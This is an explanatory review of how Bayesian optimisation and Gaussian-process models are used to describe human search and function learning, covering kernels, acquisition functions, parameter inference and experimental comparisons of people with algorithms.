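# Modelling human search as Bayesian optimisation

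## Human search and the Bayesian-optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding the best option when each try is slow or expensive. Chemists use it to choose reaction conditions, and programmers use it to tune machine-learning models. Researchers in psychology and engineering design also use it to model how people search for a good design, a high score or a place rich in rewards. The model represents what a person believes about the untried options, and a rule turns those beliefs into the next choice.

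In *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations*, for example, Sexton and Ren (2018) describe ecoRacer, a driving game in which the player has to get a vehicle round a track within a time limit using as little energy as possible. The player sets the final drive ratio (the gearing between motor and wheels) and decides where to accelerate and where to brake to recover energy. After each run the player sees the result, changes something and drives again. In the first month 124 people played more than 2,000 times, but only a few made more than 50 attempts.

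The player never sees the formula that connects a design to its energy use. A hidden rule like this, which a searcher can learn about only by trying options and seeing the results, is called a black-box function. A player's search trajectory is the ordered list of designs they tried, with the result of each.

Most searches of this kind end with most options untried. As Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) explains, a chemist who wants a better yield can vary the catalyst, ligand, solvent, temperature and concentration, but nobody can run every combination. Experiments on human search impose the same limit. In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues gave people 30 digs to find truffles on each 225-cell grid, so a participant could open at most about 13 per cent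 of the cells.

The searcher therefore has to guess the value of untried options from the results of tried ones, which requires an assumption. *Modelling Human Active Search in Optimizing Black-box Functions* (Candelieri, Perego and colleagues, 2020) points out that if any function is possible, the value at one point is no guide to the value at any other. Bayesian optimisation starts by stating the assumption as a prior, a description of what the searcher expects before seeing any results. After each result, the model updates the prior, scores every option and uses the scores to choose the next one. This repeats until the tries run out.

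### Prior and update

The surrogate model represents the searcher's beliefs. It uses the results so far to give a prediction and an uncertainty for each untried option. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel fully specify a GP. The mean function gives the result the searcher expects from each option before trying any. The kernel describes how strongly the searcher expects the results of two options to be correlated.

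Studies of human search mostly use the radial basis function kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two options and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how far a result generalises. The results of two options one unit apart have a correlation of 0.14 when ℓ = 0.5, 0.61 when ℓ = 1 and 0.88 when ℓ = 2. Wu, Schulz and colleagues explain in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* that an ℓ close to zero means the searcher learns about each option separately, and a very large ℓ means the searcher expects the results to follow something close to a straight line.

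Published length-scale values can't always be compared directly, because authors write the kernel differently. *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* (Schulz, 2018) divides the squared distance by the parameter itself, so ℓ = 1 in the formula above corresponds to 2 there. Sexton and Ren multiply the squared distance by their parameter, so ℓ = 1 corresponds to 0.5, and a larger number means narrower generalisation.

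Suppose now that the searcher has tried t options and that y is the column of results. Let K be the t × t table of kernel values between the tried options, c(x) the column of kernel values between those options and some option x, σ² the variance of the noise in each result, and I the identity matrix. For a prior mean of zero, the updated prediction for x is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

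m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the results so far. Tried options close to x tend to carry more weight, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that neighbouring tries do not count as independent evidence. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by the amount that the tried options reveal about x. Because the variance formula does not include the results y, uncertainty under a fixed kernel depends on where the searcher has looked, not on what they found.

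Using a nonzero prior mean changes little, since you only subtract it from the results before the calculation and add it back afterwards. Wu and colleagues set the prior mean to 50, the median payoff in their task.

Modelling a searcher with a GP makes an assumption about what the searcher believes, and that assumption can be wrong. Experiments on function learning, in which people predict a continuous output from a continuous input, give the GP some support as a general account. But in the task reported in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* (Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2021), people looked for an invisible hotspot on a disc, knowing beforehand that the score fell steadily with distance from it. Each move also had to stay within 0.2 inches of the last one, and over so short a distance the score surface was close to a tilted plane. Sandholtz and colleagues replaced the GP with a linear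 model, arguing that a GP would misrepresent what participants believed and so undermine any inference about how they chose.

### Scores and choices

An acquisition function gives each option a score based on the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty. Three such functions recur in research on people. In their formulas, s(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction (the square root of v(x)), f⁺ is the best result so far, and z is (m(x) − f⁺)/s(x). Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The formulas assume that higher results are better, so for a game like ecoRacer one would reverse the sign of the energy used.

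Probability of improvement (PI) is the chance of beating the best result so far:

PI(x) = Φ(z)

Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which the option should beat it, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (m(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z)

Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted value:

UCB(x) = m(x) + β s(x)

Candelieri and colleagues trace PI to Kushner in 1964 and EI to Mockus in 1975. For UCB they cite a 2010 paper by Srinivas and colleagues, who gave a schedule for changing β during a search and proved that the schedule converges.

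PI ignores the size of an improvement, so it favours small and fairly safe steps. Sandholtz and colleagues add a margin to both PI and EI, so that a new option counts only if it beats the old best by at least that much. When results are noisy, the meaning of "best so far" is less clear, because the highest result may have been luck. Wu and colleagues use the highest predicted mean among the options already tried.

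The exploration weight β in UCB can be read as a percentile, which is how Sandholtz and colleagues define UCB. A searcher with β = 1 ranks each option by the 84th percentile of its predicted result. A searcher with β = 3 uses roughly the 99.9th percentile, which is a very optimistic view of anything unfamiliar.

An algorithm tries the option with the highest score. People are less regular, and a single stray click would refute a model that gave it a probability of zero. Researchers therefore pass the scores through a softmax rule. If q(x) is the score of option x under whichever acquisition function is in use, the probability of choosing x is

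P(x) = exp(q(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q(xⱼ)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available options. When the softmax temperature τ is close to zero, the top-scoring option wins almost every time. When τ is large, all options become about equally likely. Sexton and Ren use the same rule under the name of a Boltzmann distribution, with a parameter equal to 1/τ and with an integral in place of the sum, because their design space is continuous.

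### A search with one result

When the searcher has seen only one result, the arithmetic can be done by hand. Suppose there are four positions on a line, numbered 0 to 3. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, ℓ is 1, and the searcher has tried position 0 and seen a result of 1 without noise. K is then the single number 1, so the predicted mean at distance d is the kernel value exp(−d²/2), and the variance is 1 minus the square of that value.

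| Position | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB, β = 1 | UCB, β = 3 | PI | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.99 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 3.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 3.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The scores use unrounded means and standard deviations. With β = 1, UCB chooses position 1, where the good result at position 0 still raises expectations and some uncertainty remains. With β = 3, it chooses position 2, where the searcher expects a much lower result but is much more uncertain. The switch comes at a β of about 2.4. Below about 0.5, the searcher would repeat position 0, and position 3 scores highest only once β reaches nearly 14.

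PI and EI are both highest at position 1. Both are zero at position 0, because its result is already known and offers no improvement. If the searcher could stop anywhere on the line, PI would be highest right next to position 0, where the chance of an improvement is close to one half but the likely gain is tiny.

Softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, the UCB searcher picks position 1 with probability 0.91. Raising τ to 1 lowers this to 0.32, not far above the 0.25 of a random choice. The effect of the temperature τ depends on the scale of the scores. EI scores are much closer together in this example, so the same τ of 0.1 gives position 1 a probability of only 0.44. Estimates of τ from models with different acquisition functions are therefore not comparable.

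The searcher with β = 1 now tries position 1, and the loop repeats. The standard deviation at position 2 falls from 0.99 to 0.74 whatever the result, but the predicted mean there depends on the result. If position 1 yields 1.2, the predicted mean at position 2 rises to 0.63, its UCB score becomes 1.37, and the searcher moves on to position 2. If position 1 yields only 0.2, the predicted mean at position 2 drops to −0.20, because the kernel models the function as smooth, so a steep fall suggests a further fall. No untried position then scores as high as the known result of 1 at position 0, so the searcher goes back there. The same parameters can therefore produce bold or cautious search, depending on the result of the second try.

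### From choices back to parameters

A researcher who studies people has the opposite problem of inferring ℓ, β and τ from a recorded trajectory. Sexton and Ren call this inverse Bayesian optimisation.

The searcher who has seen a result of 1 at position 0 might try position 2 next. With ℓ = 1, β = 1 and τ = 0.1, the probability of that choice is 0.06. Raising β to 3 increases it to 0.59, so the choice is about ten times as likely with the higher exploration weight. For a searcher with β = 1 and τ = 1, who chooses almost at random, the probability is 0.24, so these settings explain the choice much better than the first set but less well than the second.

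The same calculation applies to every choice in the trajectory. For each one, the model receives the results that the person had seen by then and returns a probability for the option that the person tried next. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the parameters:

L(ℓ, β, τ) = Πₜ P(xₜ₊₁ | results of the first t tries; ℓ, β, τ)

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values that make this product largest. Wu and colleagues computed them separately for each participant, searching between e⁻⁵ and e⁵ (roughly 0.007 and 148) for each parameter. Sexton and Ren used EI, which has no exploration weight, so they had no β to estimate. They estimated the length-scale parameters, the randomness, and the number of early tries a player spent getting to know the problem before the loop began. Sandholtz and colleagues used Bayesian inference and report credible intervals for the acquisition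 parameters, which show when one person's choices are consistent with several strategies.

*Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024), a review of the field, gives each parameter a psychological interpretation. The length-scale ℓ represents how widely a person generalises. The other two represent different kinds of exploration, with β measuring how strongly a person favours uncertain options and τ how randomly they choose. In the four-position example, a searcher with β = 3 and τ = 0.1 hardly ever repeats position 0, because there is nothing left to learn there, while a searcher with β = 1 and τ = 1 repeats it 22 per cent of the time. Both leave position 1 more often than a searcher with β = 1 and τ = 0.1, so counting only departures from the favourite would not distinguish the two kinds of exploration.

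Telling ℓ and β apart is harder. A searcher with ℓ = 2 and β = 1 also ranks position 2 highest after the first result, so we cannot tell from one choice whether a person generalises widely or favours uncertain positions.

### What a match could mean

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions when a Bayesian-optimisation model fits human search data well. The most modest is that the model finds good options about as fast as people do. Another is that it predicts which option a person will try next. The most ambitious is that it describes what happens in people's heads while they search. Evidence for one of these conclusions may give little support to the others.

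In *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, Borji and Itti analysed how fast people search separately from where they search. Students clicked along a blank screen to find the highest point of a hidden curve in as few clicks as they could. Borji and Itti first tested which algorithms matched the students in how often they found the peak and how many clicks they needed, and then which ones searched in the same places. Over the first 15 clicks, the Bayesian-optimisation methods closed in on the maximum about as fast as the students. That result alone doesn't show that they searched in the same places, because two searchers can approach a peak from opposite sides and reach it on the same click.

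A model can also predict people's choices well yet be slow to find high results. People tend to stay near their last choice, so a rule of picking something close to the previous option will often assign a high probability to what a person does next. But the rule ignores the results, so a searcher who followed it would not get better at finding high ones except by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran two tests. In the first, the model predicted choices in rounds that had not been used to estimate its parameters, always working from the person's own history. In the second, simulated searchers used the estimated parameters to make their own choices and learned from the results. Wu and colleagues compared the simulated learning curves with those of the participants, because a model that predicts well from a person's history can still behave differently from people when it has to generate its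 own.

Neither test shows what mental process people use. Sexton and Ren, who rely on the model, write that it is "not provably the underlying mechanism humans use". The four-position example supports their caution, because a person who always tries the spot next to the best one so far would choose position 1 after the first result, as the UCB searcher with β = 1 does. That person would need no kernel, variance or notion of uncertainty.

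Wu and colleagues' review describes studies in which researchers fitted the GP and UCB model to people's choices, then used it to predict how much reward the same people expected from unexplored options and how confident they were. The model predicted these judgments as well. This is stronger evidence than another good fit to choices would be, because the rule of trying the neighbouring spot makes no predictions about expected reward or confidence. The results support the view that people hold beliefs resembling the surrogate's estimates, but they don't show how people form those beliefs. A method that takes much less computation than inverting a matrix might lead to similar judgments.

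## Choosing the prior: what function-learning experiments support

Anyone fitting a Bayesian-optimisation model must first choose a kernel. The usual choice, the radial basis function kernel (the smooth kernel for short), represents a searcher who expects only that nearby options will give similar results. Function-learning experiments test whether people think this way. The researcher picks the inputs, so participants' answers show what they expect separately from how they choose where to look.

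### The standard experiment

Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, used a typical function-learning task. Participants imagined that they worked for NASA and were studying an organism from Mars that absorbs one element and releases another. On each trial, a bar showed the amount absorbed, and the participant predicted the amount released, then saw the true amount and the size of the error. Training lasted ten blocks of 20 trials, and every input was an odd number between 80 and 120. The hidden function was a V with its lowest point at 100.

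Participants were then tested without feedback. Fifteen of the test inputs were even numbers inside the training range, which required interpolation, and another 34 lay between 50 and 75 or between 125 and 150, which required extrapolation. The true output never rose above about 51 during training, but the V continues upwards and reaches about 120 at an input of 150. At that input, a participant who has worked out the V will answer near 120, while one who has only memorised examples will stay near 50.

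Extrapolation provides more information about the prior than interpolation does. Many priors lead to almost the same prediction between closely spaced examples, but predictions far from the examples depend mostly on the prior.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) review the findings of function-learning experiments in *A rational model of function learning*. Rising straight lines are easier to learn than falling ones, and straight lines are usually easier than curves. Curves that change direction are harder still, and cyclic functions are especially difficult, although people can learn them. When people extrapolate, they lean towards straight lines with a positive slope and an intercept of zero. After training on a quadratic function, their average predictions fall between the true curve and straight lines fitted to the nearest training points.

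The preference for rising lines shows up most directly in an experiment that Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky published in 2007. They arranged people in chains, so that each person's predictions became the next person's training data. As a chain gets longer, the original data lose their influence and the predictions come to reflect the learners' shared expectations. Each chain started from a rising line, a falling line, a U shape or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants tended to settle on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. Falling lines lasted longer than U shapes or random points.

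A GP with a prior mean of zero and a smooth kernel gives rising and falling trends equal probability, because every function is as likely as its mirror image.

### Rules, similarity and hybrids

Psychologists first explained function learning with rules. In 1963 Carroll proposed that people assume a family of functions, such as polynomials of a certain degree, and use the examples to estimate the parameters. Koh and Meyer made a similar proposal in 1991 with power laws. A learner can apply a rule to any input, so these theories readily explain why people can extrapolate. They explain interpolation less well, because people interpolate more flexibly than a fixed family of functions allows. Lucas and colleagues add that rule theorists have said little about how people acquire the rules.

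Busemeyer, DeLosh and colleagues developed the main similarity-based theory in 1997. In their Associative Learning Model (ALM), each input activates a set of nodes, most strongly those tuned to nearby values. These nodes connect to output nodes, and the model adjusts the connection weights after each error. It interpolates well because similar inputs activate many of the same nodes, but it learns almost nothing that applies to an input far from every example. The researchers therefore added a second model, EXAM, which extrapolates along a straight line constructed from ALM's output. EXAM reproduces people's preference for straight lines but not their ability to extrapolate some curves.

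Hybrid theories apply associative learning to explicit rules. In Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke's POLE (Population of Linear Experts, 2004), each hidden unit represents a different straight line. The model learns which line to use for which inputs, so it can build a curve from short straight sections. In 2005, McDaniel and Busemeyer tested hybrids whose hidden units represented polynomial, Fourier or logistic functions.

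### Two descriptions of one calculation

*Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, 2009) uses a known result in statistics to connect the rule and similarity theories. A Bayesian learner who reasons with rules makes exactly the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel.

Suppose the learner believes that the function is a straight line but doesn't know its intercept b₀ or slope b₁:

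f(x) = b₀ + b₁x

Let the prior for b₀ and b₁ be independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In Bayesian linear regression, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update these distributions after seeing some examples, then predicts from the average line.

The same prior also implies something about the values of the function. Each value f(x) is a sum of normal variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, as a GP requires. The mean is zero, and the covariance between the values at two inputs is

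k(x, x′) = E[(b₀ + b₁x)(b₀ + b₁x′)] = 1 + xx′

because b₀² and b₁² each average 1 and the product b₀b₁ averages 0. If the prior covariance matrix of the weights is Σ instead, the kernel becomes [1 x] Σ [1 x′]ᵀ.

The two methods agree in a small example. Suppose the learner has seen one data point, a result of 3 at input 1, with a noise variance of 1. Regression gives an average intercept of 1 and an average slope of 1, so the prediction at input 4 is 5. For the GP, the kernel value between input 1 and itself is 2, and adding the noise variance gives 3. The kernel value between inputs 4 and 1 is 5. The predicted mean is therefore 5 × 3 / 3 = 5.

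Given the same example, the smooth kernel with ℓ = 1 predicts about 0.02 at input 4, because the kernel value between inputs 4 and 1 is only 0.011. Far from the data, a linear kernel's predictions continue the trend, while the smooth kernel's return to the prior mean.

The derivation also works for curves. A learner whose rules include a squared term with its own standard normal weight has the kernel 1 + xx′ + x²x′², and any other basis function adds a term in the same way. It works in the opposite direction too, because a kernel can be expanded as

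k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

where the φᵢ are functions of the input and the λᵢ are positive numbers. A zero-mean GP with this kernel makes the same predictions as regression on the functions φᵢ, with independent normal weights whose variances are λᵢ. The smooth kernel needs infinitely many of them.

The agreement with older psychological models is looser than the agreement between the two statistical methods. Griffiths and colleagues found closely related ideas but no direct formal correspondence between ALM and a GP with a smooth kernel. Lucas and colleagues later noted that ALM approximates a cubic spline, which a GP can represent. They present their model as an account of the problem people solve. People might solve it through mental processes like those in POLE or EXAM, and the GP predictions would be the same.

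### How well GP models match people

Both papers use the equivalence to build a prior that combines rules and similarity. The learner assumes that the function is a rising line, a falling line, a quadratic or some other smooth curve, and works out which kind it is from the examples. Griffiths and colleagues gave these four kinds prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. Lucas and colleagues used the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, which gives rising lines about 88 per cent of the prior probability. They took the 8 : 1 ratio between rising and falling lines from the 2007 experiment with chains of learners.

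The first test was whether the models make larger errors on the functions that people find harder. It used 13 functions from earlier experiments, for which McDaniel and Busemeyer had compiled the average human error. These errors ranged from 0.10 for a straight line to 0.68 for a cyclic function. The researchers trained each model on the same functions and correlated its errors with the human ones. In the 2009 paper, the correlation was 0.92 for the four-part prior and 0.83 for ALM. The hybrid with logistic functions reached 0.93, but it was slightly worse than the four-part prior at ranking the functions by human error.

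The high correlations depend heavily on the cyclic function, which is far harder than the rest for both people and models. Without it, the published errors give a correlation of about 0.73 for the GP model with the four-part prior and 0.48 for ALM, so the GP model keeps its advantage but matches people less closely. The test is also not fully independent of the prior, because both teams chose the prior probabilities with the known order of difficulty in mind, although they did not tune them to these scores.

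The second test compared extrapolations. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel had trained people on a linear, an exponential and a quadratic function and recorded their average predictions outside the training range. Lucas and colleagues correlated these averages with each model's predictions. The table shows these correlations alongside those from their version of the difficulty test.

| Model | Difficulty | Linear | Exponential | Quadratic |
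|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | – | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| GP, linear kernels only | 0.66 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.277 |
| GP, smooth kernel only | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.921 |
| GP, four-part prior | 0.89 | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
| GP, several relationships | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

The smooth kernel does surprisingly well, beating the four-part prior on difficulty and, by a wide margin, on the quadratic function. This is partly because correlation ignores slope and offset, so any prediction that rises roughly in step with the human average scores highly, even if it rises much too slowly. The near-perfect scores for the linear function are therefore weak evidence about which prior people hold. EXAM has the best extrapolation scores, but its designers had fitted two parameters separately to each function, whereas each GP model used one set of parameters for all functions.

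The last row of the table is an extension that allows the examples to come from more than one relationship. Each example joins an existing relationship with a probability that grows with the number of examples already in it, or starts a new one with a probability that depends on a parameter. Nearby inputs are more likely to share a relationship. Lucas and colleagues added this extension because people sometimes see two relationships where one curve would be enough. In one of the 2004 experiments behind POLE, the training points formed two parallel lines with a gap between them. Many participants gave answers in the gap that fitted one line or the other.

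A single GP can't reproduce those answers. For each input it predicts a normal distribution, whose single peak falls between the two lines, where few people answer. The extended model predicted two peaks, as in people's answers, though Lucas and colleagues could check it against only 12 individual participants. In a simulated chain of learners, the model also drifted towards rising lines, but more slowly than people did.

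### Estimating the kernel from people's answers

All these models start from a prior that the researcher has chosen. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, tried to estimate the kernel from the extrapolations themselves. They showed people part of a curve, asked them to continue it, and treated each continuation as a random draw from what the person believed after seeing the data. If y is the visible part of the curve and eⱼ is the continuation by person j, the kernel parameters θ that best explain the answers are those that maximise

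L(θ) = Πⱼ p(eⱼ | y, θ)

Each factor is the probability that a GP with those parameters assigns to one person's continuation. The method resembles inverse Bayesian optimisation, except that people report what they expect, so researchers don't have to infer it from their choices.

Having several continuations of the same curve matters because many kernels could have produced any one of them. Wilson and colleagues checked this in simulation by generating data with one kernel, continuing the curve with a second, and trying to recover the second kernel from the continuations. They recovered the fast wiggles from a single continuation, but not the long-range correlations. With more continuations, their estimate converged on the second kernel, even though the first had generated the data.

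They then asked 20 people to extrapolate a series of curves from a rational quadratic kernel, whose correlations fade more slowly with distance than those of the smooth kernel. In one common version, with ℓ = 1, the correlation at a distance of 3 is 0.18, compared with 0.011 for the smooth kernel. Correlations in the kernel estimated from people's answers also faded slowly. When the first curve was repeated at the end, people's answers were more confident and closer to the true kernel, but they still overestimated the long-range correlations. This suggests that people start the task expecting distant points to be related and adjust that expectation as they see more curves.

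Sawtooth and step functions produced a larger gap between people's extrapolations and those of standard kernels. Forty people continued one curve of each kind, and some continued the sawtooth regularly, while some continued the steps. A GP with a smooth kernel learned little of the structure in the steps. Wilson and colleagues also tried a spectral mixture kernel, which builds correlations from several fading waves and can approximate any kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs. Its predictions for the sawtooth soon returned to the prior mean.

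The estimates for these two curves are tables of covariances between the inputs tested, so they don't provide a formula for other tasks. The method also assumes that everyone's answers come from the same kernel. This is not quite true, but Wilson and colleagues accepted it because they wanted to find what people have in common. They did sort the answers into groups before estimating, and for the step function they separated plausible answers from the rest by response time and by how much the line varied.

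In a final experiment, people ranked seven curves through the same five points, ranging from very smooth to very wiggly. One curve was the function that had generated the data, and another had the length-scale that best explained the points under the GP. The curve with the best-fitting length-scale came first in 37 per cent of 200 rankings, more often than the true function. People ranked the wiggly curves low, as the GP predicted, but they were more tolerant of curves that were too smooth. The usual method of fitting a length-scale already tends to overestimate ℓ when there are few data points, so people's preference for smoothness adds to a bias in the same direction.

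### Building functions from parts

A slow fade in correlation describes people's expectations but doesn't explain why they recognise a sawtooth pattern. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed that people build complicated functions from a few simple ones. Their model combines up to three kernels, drawn from a linear kernel, a periodic kernel and the smooth kernel, by adding or multiplying them, which always produces a valid kernel. Adding a linear and a periodic kernel describes a regular cycle on top of a steady trend, while multiplying them describes a cycle whose swings grow or shrink in proportion to the trend.

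In the first experiment, 52 people saw the beginning of a curve and chose between three continuations. They picked the one from the combined kernels 69 per cent of the time, the spectral mixture kernel 17 per cent and the smooth kernel 14 per cent. The curves came from combined kernels, which gave that model an advantage, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with 65 people and curves from the spectral mixture kernel. People still chose the combined continuation 68 per cent of the time. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the preference doesn't depend on which kernel generated the curves.

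In another experiment, people repeatedly compared their current continuation of a curve with a new proposal and kept the one they preferred. The curves, shown without labels, included real records of airline passengers, gym memberships, web searches for the band Wham! and carbon dioxide from a volcano. How often people settled on each combination correlated at 0.83 with how well that combination explained the data.

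Choosing among ready-made curves is easier than producing one, so Schulz and colleagues also had 36 people draw lines through clouds of points with gaps in them. The table gives the average distance between the drawn lines and each kernel's predictions, so smaller numbers mean a closer match.

| Kernel | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 58.3 | 83.9 |
| Smooth | 55.8 | 97.9 |
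| Spectral mixture | 87.0 | 110.5 |

The smooth kernel was about as good as the combined one between the known points, but clearly worse beyond them. In models of search, the smooth kernel is therefore most trustworthy once a person has tried options on all sides of those being considered, and least trustworthy early in a search or when the person is considering a region beyond everything tried so far.

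People in these experiments saw whole graphs rather than one result at a time. Schulz reports in the thesis summary that the finding also held in the standard trial-by-trial task. That experiment compared functions from combined kernels with functions from the spectral mixture kernel, chosen to be similar on many statistical measures. People learned the combined functions more easily, and the combined model best described their predictions inside and outside the training range. Across eight kinds of experiment, people also remembered such functions better and noticed changes in them more readily.

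### Different people, different priors

Most of the evidence so far comes from averages, which can hide large differences between people. In the task with the V-shaped function, McDaniel and colleagues had earlier found that everyone could interpolate but only some people could extrapolate. The others gave flat answers within the range of outputs they had seen. To test whether this difference lasts, Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory. Those who looked for rules in one learning task tended to do so in the others, and this tendency was unrelated to working memory.

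These differences complicate the extrapolation test in the previous table of GP models. For the quadratic function, some people followed the parabola and others stayed close to the nearest training value. The average prediction falls between the two, where perhaps few participants answered, so a model that matches it closely may not describe any individual. In the V-shaped task, a smooth kernel with a prior mean inside the training range behaves more like someone who memorises examples, because its predictions eventually return to that mean. A linear kernel on each side of the V behaves more like someone who has found the rule.

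Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024), in *Function estimation*, measured such differences with a GP. They gave 177 psychology students 24 scatterplots and asked them to draw the function that had produced the points. They fitted a smooth kernel to each drawn line to measure its shape, making no claim about how the student had produced it. The fitted ℓ was large for students who followed the overall trend and small for those who followed the local ups and downs.

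The length-scale, ℓ, also depended on the graph. Students drew smoother lines through 24 points than through 6, and smoother lines when the underlying function was linear than when it was quadratic. An ℓ estimated from one task may therefore not reliably predict how the same person will generalise in another. Fitting ℓ separately for each person accounts for individual differences but not for this variation between tasks.

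### What a flexible prior leaves unexplained

The claim that people learn "like a Gaussian process" (GP) rules out very little, because every kernel corresponds to a prior on functions. If people learn cyclic functions and the model can't, the researcher can add a periodic kernel, as Lucas and colleagues suggest for their own model. With enough freedom to choose kernels, a researcher can fit a GP to almost any pattern of single predictions. The claim becomes testable only when the researcher fixes the kernel, or a small set of kernels, before seeing new data. The experiments with combined kernels come closest to this, because they compare specific predictions from specific building blocks.

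A fixed prior still needs a justification. Lucas and colleagues chose one that strongly favours straight lines, but doubted that anyone could measure how common different functions are in everyday life. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, tried to estimate this by having a language model produce about 10,000 everyday relationships, such as the one between calorie intake and weight, with 20 pairs of numbers for each. About 75 per cent were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic. Most of the lines had positive slopes and offsets near zero, as people seem to expect.

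Jagadish and colleagues then trained one neural network to predict outputs in these relationships and, as a baseline, another on functions drawn from the prior of Lucas and colleagues. They compared both with people on the scatterplot task of Little and colleagues. The first network was closer to people's drawings, with a mean squared error of 0.017 for interpolation and 0.022 for extrapolation, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for the baseline. This suggests that the older prior had the wrong mixture of functions. It gives only about 1 per cent of its weight to curves, compared with about 25 per cent in the generated relationships. The result isn't evidence against GPs themselves, because both models were neural networks.

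A language model's own predictions are a poorer guide to what people expect. Jagadish and colleagues found that language models, when used directly, fitted human answers less well than their network did. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such models favour rougher functions than people do when there are few input variables.

None of this explains how a person could acquire such a prior without being told what kinds of function exist. In *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*, Segert and Cohen (2021) offer one possible mechanism. They trained a neural network without labels to give similar internal descriptions to two distorted versions of the same curve, which had been stretched, flipped and rescaled, and different descriptions to different curves. They then trained a simple classifier on these descriptions, using a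 few labelled examples.

With ten examples of each kind, the classifier was right 55 per cent of the time about which of 14 kernels had generated a curve, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. In a task modelled on the choice between two continuations, it scored 68 per cent after three examples of each kind and 81 per cent after 300. In both tasks the right answer was the kernel that had generated the curve, so these scores don't measure agreement with human choices. In addition, half of the training curves came from the combined kernels of Schulz and colleagues. The network is therefore better evidence that someone could learn these building blocks from experience than that people don't need them.

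### From predicting to searching

In all these experiments, the researcher chose which examples people saw, and participants were asked to predict accurately. A searcher chooses which options to try and usually cares only about the best results. Someone might search a function badly despite having accurate beliefs about it, or search it well with only a crude idea of its shape. Schulz's search experiments give some reason for caution, because the length-scales that best explained people's choices were smaller than those that generated the environments. In function learning, people instead lean towards smooth and simple functions. The difference may come from the prior, from how people choose, or from how the two interact in the fitted model. Borji and Itti's study is useful here because it included interpolation and extrapolation tasks alongside a search task.

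The inputs in function-learning experiments are also nearly always numbers on a single scale, and the linear, periodic and smooth kernels all depend on this. A chemist choosing between catalysts, or a designer choosing between materials, has no obvious distance to put into the formula and no line to extend beyond the options already tried. Graph and feature kernels can measure the similarity of such options, but the evidence that people expect straight lines and regular cycles does not directly support any particular one of these kernels.

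## Comparing people's searches with those of standard algorithms

The simplest way to test whether people search like a Bayesian-optimisation model is to run algorithms on the problems that people solved and measure how closely the algorithms' searches resemble theirs. This test requires no estimates for individual searchers, and it can include algorithms that have no surrogate model. The result depends heavily on how the researcher measures resemblance.

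### Twenty-three students and 24 algorithms

Borji and Itti ran seven experiments with 99 students, none of them from mathematics or engineering. In the first, 23 students searched 25 hidden curves, including polynomials, exponentials and a single narrow spike. The horizontal axis ran from −300 to 300, and each click showed the height of the curve at that point. Students decided when to stop. They gained 10 or 20 points for getting within 6 units of the peak, lost the same number for missing it, and lost one point per click.

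On average, students made 12.8 clicks and found the peak in 74 per cent of searches. The target zone covers 2 per cent of the axis, so 13 random clicks would hit it only about 23 per cent of the time. However, students did no better than chance on the spike, because the curve is flat almost everywhere and they had nothing to generalise from. They found its peak in 26 per cent of searches, with an average of 16.5 clicks.

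The 24 algorithms included local hill-climbing methods, genetic algorithms, random search and Bayesian optimisation with several acquisition functions. Borji and Itti tried many settings of each, ran every setting 200 times and drew the starting points from the students' first clicks. If success rate and number of tries count equally, the students beat all 24. Bayesian optimisation with UCB or EI came closest. DIRECT, a method that keeps dividing the range into smaller intervals, could find the peak more often than the students did, but it needed about 30 tries or more.

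Borji and Itti then took the more successful algorithms and compared their searches with the students' in four ways:

- Sequence distance compares the algorithm's first try with a student's first click, the second with the second, and so on for five clicks.
- Point-matching distance is the average distance from each place the algorithm tried to the nearest place that any student clicked.
- Location agreement takes the place where students clicked most often and asks how likely the algorithm was to search there.
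- Step-size agreement does the same for the distance between successive clicks.

Across the four measures, Bayesian optimisation with PI or UCB resembled the students most. The pattern was clearest for step size, where every Bayesian-optimisation rule was close to the students except the one that always picks the most uncertain point.

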